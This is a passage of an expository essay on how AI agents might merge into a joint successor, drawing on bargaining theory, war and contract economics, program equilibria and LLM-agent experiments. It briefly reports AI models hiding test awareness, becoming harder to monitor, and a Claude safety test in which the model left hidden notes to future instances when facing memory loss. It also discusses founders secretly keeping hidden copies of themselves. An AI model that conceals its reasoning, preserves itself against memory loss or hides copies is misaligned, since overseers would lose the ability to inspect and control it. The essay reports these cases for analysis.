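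If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives Alice the whole cake when the cake looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer this plan. But a robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights to Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out this plan. Whatever the cake's colour, it gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below a third, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above two thirds, and halves the cake if her weight is in between. At each boundary, two of these choices score equally, but no way of breaking the tie gives both Alice and Bob an expected 27.

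The plan works if the weights change with what the robot sees. Critch proved that a plan is Pareto optimal exactly when there are starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ such that, after any observations *h*, the successor maximises

*w*₁ P₁(*h*) E₁[*u*₁] + *w*₂ P₂(*h*) E₂[*u*₂].

P₁(*h*) is the probability of those observations under the first founder's original beliefs, taking the successor's actions as given. E₁[*u*₁] is the utility the first founder would expect after updating on the same observations. The successor thus judges each founder's interests by that founder's own beliefs, and gives more weight to whichever founder predicted the observations better.

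Before the successor has seen anything, a Pareto optimal plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of the two founders' expected utilities. The proof uses the fact that this sum is also the expected utility of a single agent that is unsure which of two worlds it is in. In one world, the first founder's beliefs are true and only the first founder's utility counts. In the other, the same holds for the second founder. The weights are the agent's probabilities for the two worlds, which it would revise by Bayes' rule as evidence came in.

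Suppose the founders start with equal weights, and the successor then observes something to which the first founder had given a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.3. Multiplying each weight by that founder's probability gives 0.45 and 0.15, and dividing each product by their sum gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second observation with the same probabilities would change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, and a third to about 0.96 and 0.04. If the remaining choices lie on the quarter circle, the second founder's share falls from 0.71 to 0.32 after one observation and to 0.11 after two.

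Each founder nevertheless expects to gain influence, which gives it a reason to sign. Based on its own probabilities, each expects its weight to be about 0.69 on average after one observation, although these expectations cannot both be right.

If the founders share beliefs, the probabilities cancel out and the weights stay fixed, so Harsanyi's rule is a special case. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) extend the result to any number of founders, who might be people, companies or states, and draw lessons for treaties and joint ventures as well as robots. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind and studied its behaviour in a small simulated environment.

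### Whether the losing founder would still agree

Whatever Alice and Bob expected, the plan gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, while halving the cake would have given them 20 each, or 40 in total. An observer who thought red and green equally likely would value the plan at only 15 for each of them. The plan is Pareto optimal only when judged by Alice's and Bob's contradictory beliefs, and some economists give less weight to agreement that depends on such beliefs.

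Critch does not recommend the rule either. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch called the theorem partly a negative result and described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting people bet on their own beliefs makes them more willing to share a system, but someone with badly mistaken beliefs loses a small bet at every step and can end up with almost no influence. Critch most feared that people would adopt the formula because it looked good to all of them at the start, and that some would later get "really screwed over".

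Critch and Russell acknowledge that such a contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after its bets are settled. Their model leaves out founders that keep some control over the successor. If the delivery company could still recall its lorries, it might do so once its weight had fallen to 0.1. Founders that expected this would have a reason to make the handover irreversible, but that would also trap anyone who had signed by mistake.

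Sharing information first would reduce the problem. Critch suggests that one party might give up some of its weight in exchange for what the other knows. The timing of the bargain also matters. Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement* models experts with different beliefs who choose a treatment by Nash bargaining, but only after a dataset has become public. If Alice and Bob waited until they had seen the cake, they would have nothing left to bet on, and Nash's solution would be to cut it in half. Founders of an AI system can't wait for all the evidence, because the successor will keep making observations for as long as it runs.

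Dai replied to Critch's result by suggesting that AIs that expect to merge would use a decision method that survives merging. Dai had developed updateless decision theory and suspected that it might already be such a method. An updateless agent chooses the plan that looked best before it made any observations and keeps to it.

In the cake example, the bet as a whole plan is worth 27 to each person, and the equal split is worth 20. A successor that adds up what each plan is worth to the two people, with fixed equal weights, therefore chooses the bet. If the cake then looks red, the successor follows the plan and gives Alice all of it, without changing its weights. Critch's proof starts from the same weighted sum, so fixed weights fail only if the successor uses them to choose again after each observation. An updateless founder that lost the bet would also not want to reverse the deal, since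 it would still judge the plan by its original beliefs.

Dai's reply makes the successor consistent, but the founder with worse predictions still ends up with nothing. Dai had not worked the idea out in detail and, like Critch, left out uncertainty about the results of calculations that an agent has not finished, though real agents often change their minds by thinking longer, without observing anything new.

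### Merging without a utility function

Both Harsanyi's theorem and Nash's solution require utility functions. A common objection is that present AI systems are neural networks, and whatever goals they have are spread through billions of parameters, so nobody can write down their utility functions in order to combine them.

Dai answered that the founders might not need a formula if they could isolate the part of each network that evaluates outcomes and train the successor to maximise a weighted average of the two scores. They would still have to look inside both networks to set the weights, because a network that multiplied all its scores by ten would otherwise get ten times the influence. Dai also suggested that if the evaluating part of existing networks cannot be isolated, AIs designed with a separable one might gain a competitive advantage, because they could merge.

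The founders could also negotiate a successor without finding any utility functions. The warehouse and delivery agents might agree on a written list of priorities, train a candidate on it, and check its decisions in a few thousand test cases until both accepted it. Their fallbacks would still influence the result, since either could reject the candidate. But the test cases would not cover everything, so the successor's goal would have gaps, as an incomplete contract does. Dai compared this to two people raising a child with some of each person's values. Parents usually hand over their resources as late as possible, but merging AIs would do so immediately.

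Ngo came to think that a merger depends less on whether an agent maximises a utility function than on whether others can tell what its goals are. Companies can merge partly because their owners mostly want the same simple thing, a higher share price. Royal marriages could unite kingdoms because they treated the rulers' interests as those of the whole country. Dai worried that this would pressure AIs and people to simplify their goals before they understood them, so that they could join a powerful coalition. Ngo answered that most agents don't want simpler goals, so they share an interest in limiting competition to simplify them.

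In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) replace utility functions with the probabilities an agent gives to possible outputs, which every language model has. They measure how much an agent likes an output by the logarithm of the probability it gives that output. They then ask when combining several agents makes all of them better off.

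Suppose two agents choose among three schedules, and both assign 90% probability to the first. One assigns 9% to the second and 1% to the third, and the other does the reverse. There are two standard ways to combine these probabilities.

| | First schedule | Second schedule | Third schedule | Each agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 90% | 9% or 1% | 1% or 9% | −0.358 |
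| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.445 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.318 |

Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which is equivalent to choosing at random which agent decides. Both agents do worse than they would alone, because each sometimes gets the schedule it likes least. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities (after taking their square roots, if the weights are equal) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. This lowers the probability of the schedules the agents disagree on and raises the probability of the one they both like, so both gain.

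Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one agent without harming another. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes, if one agent gives packing overnight a 90% probability and the other gives it 70%, the combined probability lies between them, and the first agent does worse than it would alone. For some groups of agents, no choice of weights benefits everyone.

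Logarithmic pooling is closely related to Harsanyi's rule because it takes a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and converts it back into probabilities. Most neural networks compute a raw score for each option before turning the scores into probabilities, so adding two networks' raw scores has the same effect. Two models with the same list of possible outputs could be combined this way without anyone having to identify a utility function in either.

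The result applies only indirectly to mergers. Lee and colleagues mainly want to describe competing tendencies within one network, and their proofs concern a single choice. They also compare the combination with what an agent would get if its own probabilities came true, as if it had no rivals. A founder with rivals would usually have a worse fallback, so it might gain from combinations that fail their test. The probability a model assigns to a word may also be a poor guide to what the model would try to achieve as an agent.

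### A successor that keeps the founders' voices

Ngo has also questioned whether founders should want a single fixed goal. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo describes an agent as a coalition of goals that bargain with one another, and suggests that goals which became influential early could keep that influence after others had become much more sophisticated. Such a coalition would need something to hold it to its agreements, because later versions of the agent would be under pressure to break burdensome promises made by earlier ones. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its predecessors' promises must expect its successors to break its own. Ngo describes the whole approach as speculative.

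Ngo later applied the idea to agents that join together. A weighted sum gives each founder a reason to misstate its utilities, and it requires the founders to choose weights before they know what decisions the successor will face. Ngo suggests that they bargain over a procedure instead. In the standard example, one party cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, so neither has to reveal how much it likes cake. For a more complex successor, Ngo proposes prediction markets to combine the founders' beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to settle values. Ngo sees Critch's theorem as support for using prediction markets, because they also move influence towards those who predict well. But Ngo has only conjectured that bargaining agents would arrive at such a system.

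One critic replied that merging AIs would accept only a Pareto optimal outcome, and that any such outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, with a coin toss to choose between tied outcomes where the frontier is flat. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage. If each partner makes some of the decisions, their choices will sometimes clash. Letting one partner make all the decisions would avoid this, but the other could not rely on that partner to remain considerate. Democracies accept some inefficiency for the same reason.

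Which side of the disagreement is right depends on whether the founders can verify before the handover that the successor has the agreed goal. If they can, the weighted sum wastes less. If they can't, a founder may prefer a procedure that lets it object later. The warehouse and delivery agents might then each keep a vote on the shared schedule. This would leave them some residual control rights, so the arrangement would be closer to a joint venture than to a full merger.

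## Trust and enforcement: when contracts can replace a merger

If contracts worked perfectly, few agents would need to merge. If the warehouse and delivery agents could write down what each should do in every situation, and a free and infallible court enforced all of it, they could agree to do what a single agent replacing them both would have done, and divide the gains in money. They would pack overnight, install the conveyor and share the cost of a flooded road, and each company would keep its own agent. A merger might still save some effort in passing information, but the main reason to merge is that contracts can't enforce some promises.

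### Why rational rivals fight

War is an extreme case of failing to agree. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have shared.

In Fearon's example, two sides divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. War is worth $30 to each side on average, so both prefer a division that gives each more than $30 over war. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B fractions *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> of the prize, both prefer any division that gives A between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> of it. This assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake.

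Private information can hide this range, because two sides that both expect to win may reject every division. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree about their chances, so if they disagree, one of them must know something that it will not or cannot reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about the forces in the region. But revealing its plans would have made them less likely to work, and Russia had no reason to believe unsupported claims about the quality of the Japanese army.

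Two sides can also agree about their strength and still fight, because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose that whoever attacks first in the $100 example wins three times out of four. Attacking first is worth $55, so neither side will leave the other alone for less, but there is only $100 to divide. Fearon doubts that such a large advantage has often caused a war by itself, but smaller ones reduce the number of deals that would hold.

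A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose A and B divide $100 a year, and each values a year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth $1,000 today. B has an even chance of winning a war for the whole stream now, but only a 20% chance from next year on, and a war costs each side $100. Fighting now is worth $400 to B. If B waits, A can give it the full $100 this year, but after that A will offer only what B could still get by fighting, which is worth $90 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most $190 to B, so it attacks. Both sides would prefer a deal that paid B $45 a year forever, which would be worth $450 to B and $550 to A, but A cannot bind itself to keep paying once it is stronger.

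An AI system improving much faster than its rivals could put them in B's position. Fearon notes that the rising side may gain by giving away some of its new strength. For an AI system, this might mean transferring computers to a rival.

Fearon thinks stakes that seem indivisible, such as a throne, rarely explain a war, because the sides could pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. A lottery can give each side a fair chance, but it settles the dispute only if the loser accepts the result.

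### A lottery the loser can ignore

Dai gave an example in which A and B both know that A would win a war between them with probability 0.9 and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could avoid that cost by rolling a ten-sided die instead and letting A take over B on nine of the ten numbers. But if nobody can enforce the result, A can attack after losing the roll. B's chance of losing then rises from 0.9 to 0.99, because A can either win the roll, with probability 0.9, or lose it and win the war, with probability 0.1 × 0.9.

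The table adds an assumption that everything at stake is worth $20 trillion to whoever ends up controlling it.

| | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| War | $17 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Die roll that both accept | $18 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Die roll, but A attacks if it loses | $19.7 trillion | $0.1 trillion |

Both prefer an honest roll to a war, but B would rather fight than roll the die with an opponent that will ignore a loss. The last row also assumes that B surrenders if it loses the roll. With these numbers, B would expect $1 trillion from fighting and nothing from surrendering, so it would also fight after losing, and the roll would not prevent a war.

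Dai also considered a buyout, in which B accepts a takeover and A compensates it for the 10% chance it gives up. But once A is in control, it can take the compensation back. A common successor would avoid both problems, whatever weights the two sides had agreed on, because after the handover there would be no separate A to break the deal.

### Reputation, penalties and deposits

Merging is a drastic way to make a promise binding, and companies usually rely on cheaper ones, such as reputation. Reputation works when future business is worth more than cheating. Each company gains $75 a day from the packing contract, so cheating for a one-off gain of $600 pays only if the contract has fewer than eight days left.

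Reputation also depends on partners knowing whom they are dealing with. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems that people and firms rely on, and that agents may be able to erase or falsify their records. They cite a 2025 model by Pei in which cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, though it sometimes survives among shorter-lived players.

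Reputation also does not help if the first betrayal is final. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but both prefer peace to a gunfight. A dead gunslinger cannot retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings does not protect either of them.

A contract can also set a penalty for breach, as in Coase's reply about the factories and the laundry, which can deter even a party with no future business to lose. But a court has to detect the breach and find something to seize. If an agent saves $500 by cheating and the court detects one breach in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $10,000. An agent that owns nothing can ignore the penalty. Hadfield and Koh note that agents treated as legal persons would need assets in their own names that a court could seize. The alternative is to make a registered person or company legally responsible for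 each agent, but few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor prevent.

The parties can solve the collection problem by leaving deposits with a third party. A deposit has to be larger than the gain from cheating, which is easy to arrange for a $500 contract. In Dai's example, A expects to gain $17 trillion by attacking after a lost roll, so it would have to deposit more than that with someone it could not also attack. The third party also has to judge who broke the agreement, and each side has a reason to bribe it. Software can hold the money instead, but it can only release the money based on what sensors record, such as pallets arriving at a dock.

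### Agents that read each other's code

AI agents might be able to use a form of commitment that people cannot. Suppose the two agents face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can share its true schedule or conceal it. If both share, each company gains $75. If only one conceals, its company gains $100 and the other loses $25. If both conceal, neither company gains anything. Concealing earns an agent's company $25 more whatever the other agent does, so both conceal and each company misses out on $75.

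In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs in which neither player would gain by replacing their own. The simplest cooperative program shares if the other program is identical to itself and conceals otherwise. If both companies submit this program, both share. A company gains nothing by switching to a program that conceals, because the two programs would no longer match and the other company's program would conceal too. The idea of cooperating only with an identical program goes back at least to 1984, according to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022).

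However, one extra space in the code would also stop them from matching, so the rule is of little use to agents from different developers. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a program that cooperates if it can find a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even if their code differs, although each first needs a proof about the other. Their rules guarantee that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this "if" statement can also prove that both cooperate, so the programs find the proof they need.

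Another approach is to simulate the other program and copy what it does, which Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) study in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If both programs did only this, neither would ever finish. Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that each program should cooperate with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulate the other. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the next, so both programs cooperate. If a company always concealed, the other would share only 5% of the time, and the first would expect $5 instead of $75. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) finds that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other.

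These results show that separate agents could in theory make binding commitments without a court or a merger. But the behaviour of present AI agents comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can prove theorems of this kind about them. Simulation is more practical, but it requires a working copy of the other agent, which the warehouse company could use to find out the delivery agent's lowest acceptable price. Each company would also have to know that the code it had read actually controlled the docks or the lorries.

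### Gains that private information blocks

Even a perfect court can enforce only the deals that the parties reach, and private information can keep them from reaching deals that would benefit both. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite analyzed a trade in which only the buyer knows what the goods are worth, only the seller knows what they cost, and neither can be sure that a trade would bring any gain. They proved that if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a trade whenever it would benefit both.

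The difficulty is getting both companies to report honestly, because the warehouse company has a reason to overstate its costs and the delivery company has a reason to understate its savings. One remedy is to make each company's price depend only on the other's report. If the cost is $300 and the saving is $500, the delivery company pays $300 and the warehouse company receives $500. Neither company can then gain by lying, but somebody else has to supply the $200 difference.

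Suppose instead that nobody supplies it, and that the cost and the saving are each equally likely to be anywhere between $200 and $600. The best possible procedure then allows a deal only when the saving exceeds the cost by at least $100. The original night shift still goes ahead. With the conveyor, the cost is $420 and the saving is $500, so the deal fails even though it would gain the companies $80 a day. On average the companies gain about $56 a day out of a possible $67. Fearon uses the same theorem to suggest that private information does more damage when there are few deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

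Merging has the same problem, because the companies first have to agree to merge. Suppose everyone knows that a combined company would earn $1,000 a day. Each company could earn between $300 and $700 a day alone, and only it knows how much. If the warehouse company is the buyer, it will pay at most $1,000 minus what it could earn alone, and the delivery company will accept no less than what it could earn alone. The mathematics is the same as for the night shift. If all the amounts in each range are equally likely, even the best procedure produces a merger only when merging adds at least $100 a day.

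Companies that merge have to overcome the problem only once, whereas separate companies face it again whenever they renegotiate. AI agents might let a jointly built program read both sides' private records, output a price and then delete its data. Each side would still have to check the program and make sure the other had not given it false records.

### Checking a successor

All these methods depend on verification, and Dai expected a new successor to be easier to verify than an existing AI, which can display one program and run another. If two founders build a successor together on computers they both monitor, each can see all the code and training data and doesn't have to trust the other's description of something it built years ago.

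Joint construction therefore does more to establish which program is running than what that program will do. If a program is short and handwritten, identifying it is almost enough to predict its behaviour. But developers train today's agents instead of writing their goals line by line, so they cannot be sure what the agents are optimising.

A developer checking its own model has about as much access as a founder could hope for. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged it "very unlikely" that the company's models had serious and widespread bad tendencies that its tests had missed. Anthropic based this judgement on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training methods it had used, and its assessment of the models themselves. But it acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than it believed, or have hidden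 abilities.

Anthropic rates the risk that someone deliberately built misalignment into its models as low. Two rival founders of a joint successor would find this harder to guard against, because each would gain by secretly making the successor favour that founder's goals.

Outsiders currently see less than the developer does. The research organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's argument in October, working only from the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR expects different terms in future. A founder that could inspect a successor only under the terms of this review would have to rely heavily on its partner's honesty.

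Founders could also inspect the successor's internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words and another to reconstruct that activity from the description. An accurate reconstruction implies that the description carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test without saying so. Automated investigators using the method were also better than others at identifying what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. However, the training directly rewards only accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions.

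Fully understanding a successor looks further off. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks to work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

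Anthropic's team made the change partly because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in the future, which makes tools that look inside a model more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in its own tests that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers do not understand their limits well.

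Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If that is right, founders could inspect a successor in much more detail, but they would still have to work out from millions of understandable parts what the whole system would do once it controlled the docks and the lorries.

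A founder may not need to be certain that the successor will keep to the agreed goal, though. Suppose it would get 100 alone and 120 from a successor that did. It should accept up to a one-in-six chance that the successor will leave it with nothing. If a contract would already give it 115, the limit falls to one in 24. Better contracts therefore make founders demand more proof before they merge.

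### Hidden copies and withheld resources

A founder could approve of the successor and still cheat during the handover. Suppose two founders have 100 computers each and get 1 unit of value from each computer. The successor would get 1.2 units from each, and the founders would split the total equally. If both hand over everything, each gets 120. If one secretly keeps 20 computers, the successor produces 216, so the honest founder gets 108 and the other gets 128, including 20 from its hidden computers. If both keep 20, each gets 116. A founder gets 1 unit from a computer it hides but only 0.6 from one it hands over, so the merger is another prisoner's dilemma.

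The founders could fix this by giving each one a share in proportion to what it hands over. A computer would then be worth 1.2 to the founder that contributed it. But that would not stop a founder from keeping a reserve to attack the successor later, or from holding back something harder to count than computers, such as an unpublished discovery.

Software is especially easy to hold back. A founder can hand over all its known copies and leave one on a rented server, and no inspection can prove that a file does not exist anywhere. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself when it faced losing its memory. Leaving notes is far from planning to survive a merger, but the test suggests that inspectors should look for hidden data. A hidden copy with no computers or money would pose little threat to a successor that controlled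 most of both, so inspectors could concentrate on large data centres, which are much harder to conceal.

The founders could also transfer their resources in small steps, each waiting for the other before continuing, so that neither would gain much by stopping. Fearon describes how this can fail if a single step matters too much. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and a destructive war followed. Fearon's analysis suggests that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power sharply. Founders can hand over computers a few at a time, but handing over a full copy of a founder's weights reveals all its abilities at once. It is also hard to shut down the original systems gradually, and a founder still running after the other had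 shut down would have an advantage.

### When two blocs remain

In Dai's other proposal, AIs rewrite their own goals to match. This relies on a trusted third party, which the last two blocs would not have.

The two blocs could build a referee together. If the referee were strong enough to punish either bloc, it would be the highest authority in their world, which is close to Bostrom's definition of a singleton. The blocs would have to examine its goals as carefully as those of a common successor, so they would save little effort by not merging. They could also leave a third bloc independent to act as the referee, but that bloc would have its own interests and could side with one of them against the other.

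A weaker referee that could only watch and report might be enough in some cases. In the example where whoever attacks first wins three times out of four, no division of the $100 is stable. If early warning cut the attacker's chance of winning to 60%, attacking first would be worth $40, and any division that gave each side at least that much would be stable. The blocs could do the watching themselves, using something like the joint inspection teams Shulman imagined for superorganisms.

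With good warning and strong defences, two blocs could keep trading under contracts indefinitely and would have less reason to risk a final merger. Warning would help less if one bloc were growing much faster than the other, because the slower bloc could see exactly how its position would worsen and might attack while it still had an even chance of winning.

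## Experiments with language-model agents

The theory so far assumes agents that can work out which arrangement benefits them most and act on it. Researchers have started to test parts of this on language models by letting them choose partners, divide rewards and make deals. Others have compared one agent with a team on the same job, which gives some idea of what a single successor might do better.

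### Choosing partners

In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu had six agents form groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each round, every agent looked at the current groups and considered whether to move, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds. The study ran 2,400 episodes, 400 for each of six ways of choosing moves.

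An arrangement is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather join another group or work alone. It is in the core if no set of agents would all gain by forming a new group together. Suppose three agents earn nothing alone, lose $10 each in any pair and gain $20 each as a trio. Staying separate is Nash-stable, because any single move creates a losing pair, but it is not in the core, because all three would gain by joining at once.

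An arrangement can also be in the core without being Nash-stable, because Nash stability ignores whether a group wants its new member. In an example from the paper, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and each gets about 0.32 if they work together. Staying separate is in the core, since the strong agent would lose by pairing up. But the weak agent would rather join the strong one, which would then leave, so no arrangement is Nash-stable.

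| How the agents chose | Nash-stable outcomes | Same preference when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 64% |
| Joining whichever group paid most at once | 52.1% | 71% |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several lines of reasoning and a vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

The structured prompt required each agent to compare the members' abilities, look for gaps it could fill, and estimate how well the group would perform and how much effort coordination would take before stating a preference. Stability rose almost in step with consistency, so much of the improvement may have come from agents changing their preferences less often. With the same prompt, stability fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

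However, a stable group was not necessarily a profitable one. The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the 73.2% is how often the agents were content with their groups. The paper's formula for a group's value averages the group's best score in each of the three skills, then subtracts a coordination cost of 0.15 × *k*^1.3, where *k* is the number of agents in the group. The members share the result equally. The next table applies this formula to the paper's worked example.

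| | Average of best scores | Coordination cost | Group's value | Each agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Second agent alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Third agent alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| First and second together | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three together | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Guo, Wu and Yiu compare only the last two rows and conclude that the pair is better than the trio. But each member of the pair would get about three times as much by working alone.

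The same is true of the six agents in the experiment. By the formula, each would have received between 0.51 and 0.57 alone and less than 0.2 in any pair, so the only Nash-stable arrangement was for all six to work separately. Yet under the structured prompt, the average group had about two members. Either the agents misjudged what was good for them, or the formula overstates how much agents lose by working together. A condition in which every agent worked alone could have helped settle this, but the study did not include one.

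The models date from early 2024 and are much less capable than current ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu expect newer models to be more consistent and so to form stable groups more often, but they leave testing this to later work.

### Dividing the reward

*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would cooperate if they had a method for sharing the proceeds. In its simplest game, Escape Room, one player can pay 1 to pull a lever that lets the other leave and earn 10. Neither player gains by pulling the lever unless the other pays for it. Together they gain 9, so each player's Shapley value is 4.5, and the player who leaves should pay the other 5.5.

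The players ran on DeepSeek-V3. They consistently failed to escape without negotiation and succeeded only occasionally with ordinary negotiation. They cooperated when prompted to consider whether their actions helped or harmed the other player and to propose a payment, but whoever reached an agreement first could take an unfair share. When they also estimated their Shapley values after the game and negotiated again, the payments came close to each player's contribution.

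In a longer game, four players had ten turns to defeat an enemy. A player earned 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the enemy's attacks, although the team could not win without this support. The team also earned a bonus of up to 100 points, depending on how quickly it won and how many players survived. With ordinary negotiation, the players attacked too much and left their teammates exposed. With the full method, they shared the work of drawing attacks and performed better. When they skipped the final calculation, the player who drew the most attacks received about 5% to 6% too little on the two easier levels.

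These results show that language models can follow a rule for dividing rewards, but the rule was given to them in the prompts. The estimate is also cruder than a real Shapley value, which depends on what every smaller team would have achieved, because the formula for completed games uses only each player's contribution to the full team. If each Escape Room player claimed everything the pair would lose without that player, each would claim the whole gain of 9.

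The method looked less precise in a simulated software company. For a program that calculates body mass index, the programmer received 25% of the reward, although the project's own measure put the programmer's contribution at 31% to 47%. The chief technology officer also received 25%, for a contribution of 5% to 12%. Hua and colleagues call these rewards "human-assigned", so they may be weak evidence of how agents would divide the money themselves.

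### Making and keeping deals

Agents need to find the gains from cooperating before they can divide them well. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) had two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. In the basic version, the first agent values each unit of good A at 2 and each unit of good B at 1, and the second agent has the opposite values. Together they get 400 if each takes all of the good it values more, but only 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods equally.

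The study used two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, and ran 30 negotiations per model in each condition. In free conversation, successful deals captured 75% and 76% of the maximum, about what an equal split would give. A fixed format for offers and replies raised this to 84% for Scout but left Llama 3.1 at 76%. A program that checked each message against the rules made the results less variable. Nearly all negotiations ended in a deal, so the main loss came from trades the agents missed.

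The next test was an auction with three bidders, who valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid, so no bidder could gain by lying, as with a price that depends only on the other side's report. The bidder with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. Scout's winning bid was always 90, but Llama 3.1's was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100. These errors did no harm because every winning bid was above 65, but with closer values they could have given the item to the wrong bidder. A language model may therefore misreport its value even under a rule that gives a rational agent no reason to lie.

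In a third test, three agents had to agree on who would do each of five tasks, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. Mergers of three or more agents would need similar agreements, but this result is weak evidence that language models cannot reach them. The agents had six rounds to agree on an identical list, and Albayaydh and Zhao think the strict format and the small model may explain the failures.

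*Cooperate to Compete* (2026) reports that, in an alliance game, its standard agents followed through on 70.2% of their commitments and human players on 65.4%. The margins of error overlap, so the agents may not have been more reliable than people. Agents instructed to negotiate aggressively were more deceptive.

Some agents may appear to cooperate only out of habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which six players must jointly contribute enough to avoid a loss, as countries might to limit climate change. The paper notes that a prompt with a group target and a fixed number of rounds can suggest an equal split, so an agent that merely copies the split looks cooperative. The game therefore includes situations where contributing again cannot benefit the player, such as when the group has already met its target. An agent that still contributes then is not responding to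 its own incentives.

The prompt can matter more than the situation in bargaining too. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the levels of patience assigned to the agents mattered more than the situation did. The agents had all the information they needed to calculate a good strategy, but were not told what it was.

### One agent or several

A merger might also change how well the work gets done. Studies that compare one agent with a team are relevant because the team members share a goal, so any losses come from dividing up the work and passing on information (Hanson's concern) rather than from conflicts of interest.

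*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from the same year in which Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of failure in teams of agents. This count does not show whether a single agent would do better. A fair comparison has to give the team and the single agent the same computing power, because five agents that debate for two rounds produce about ten answers, while a single agent produces one.

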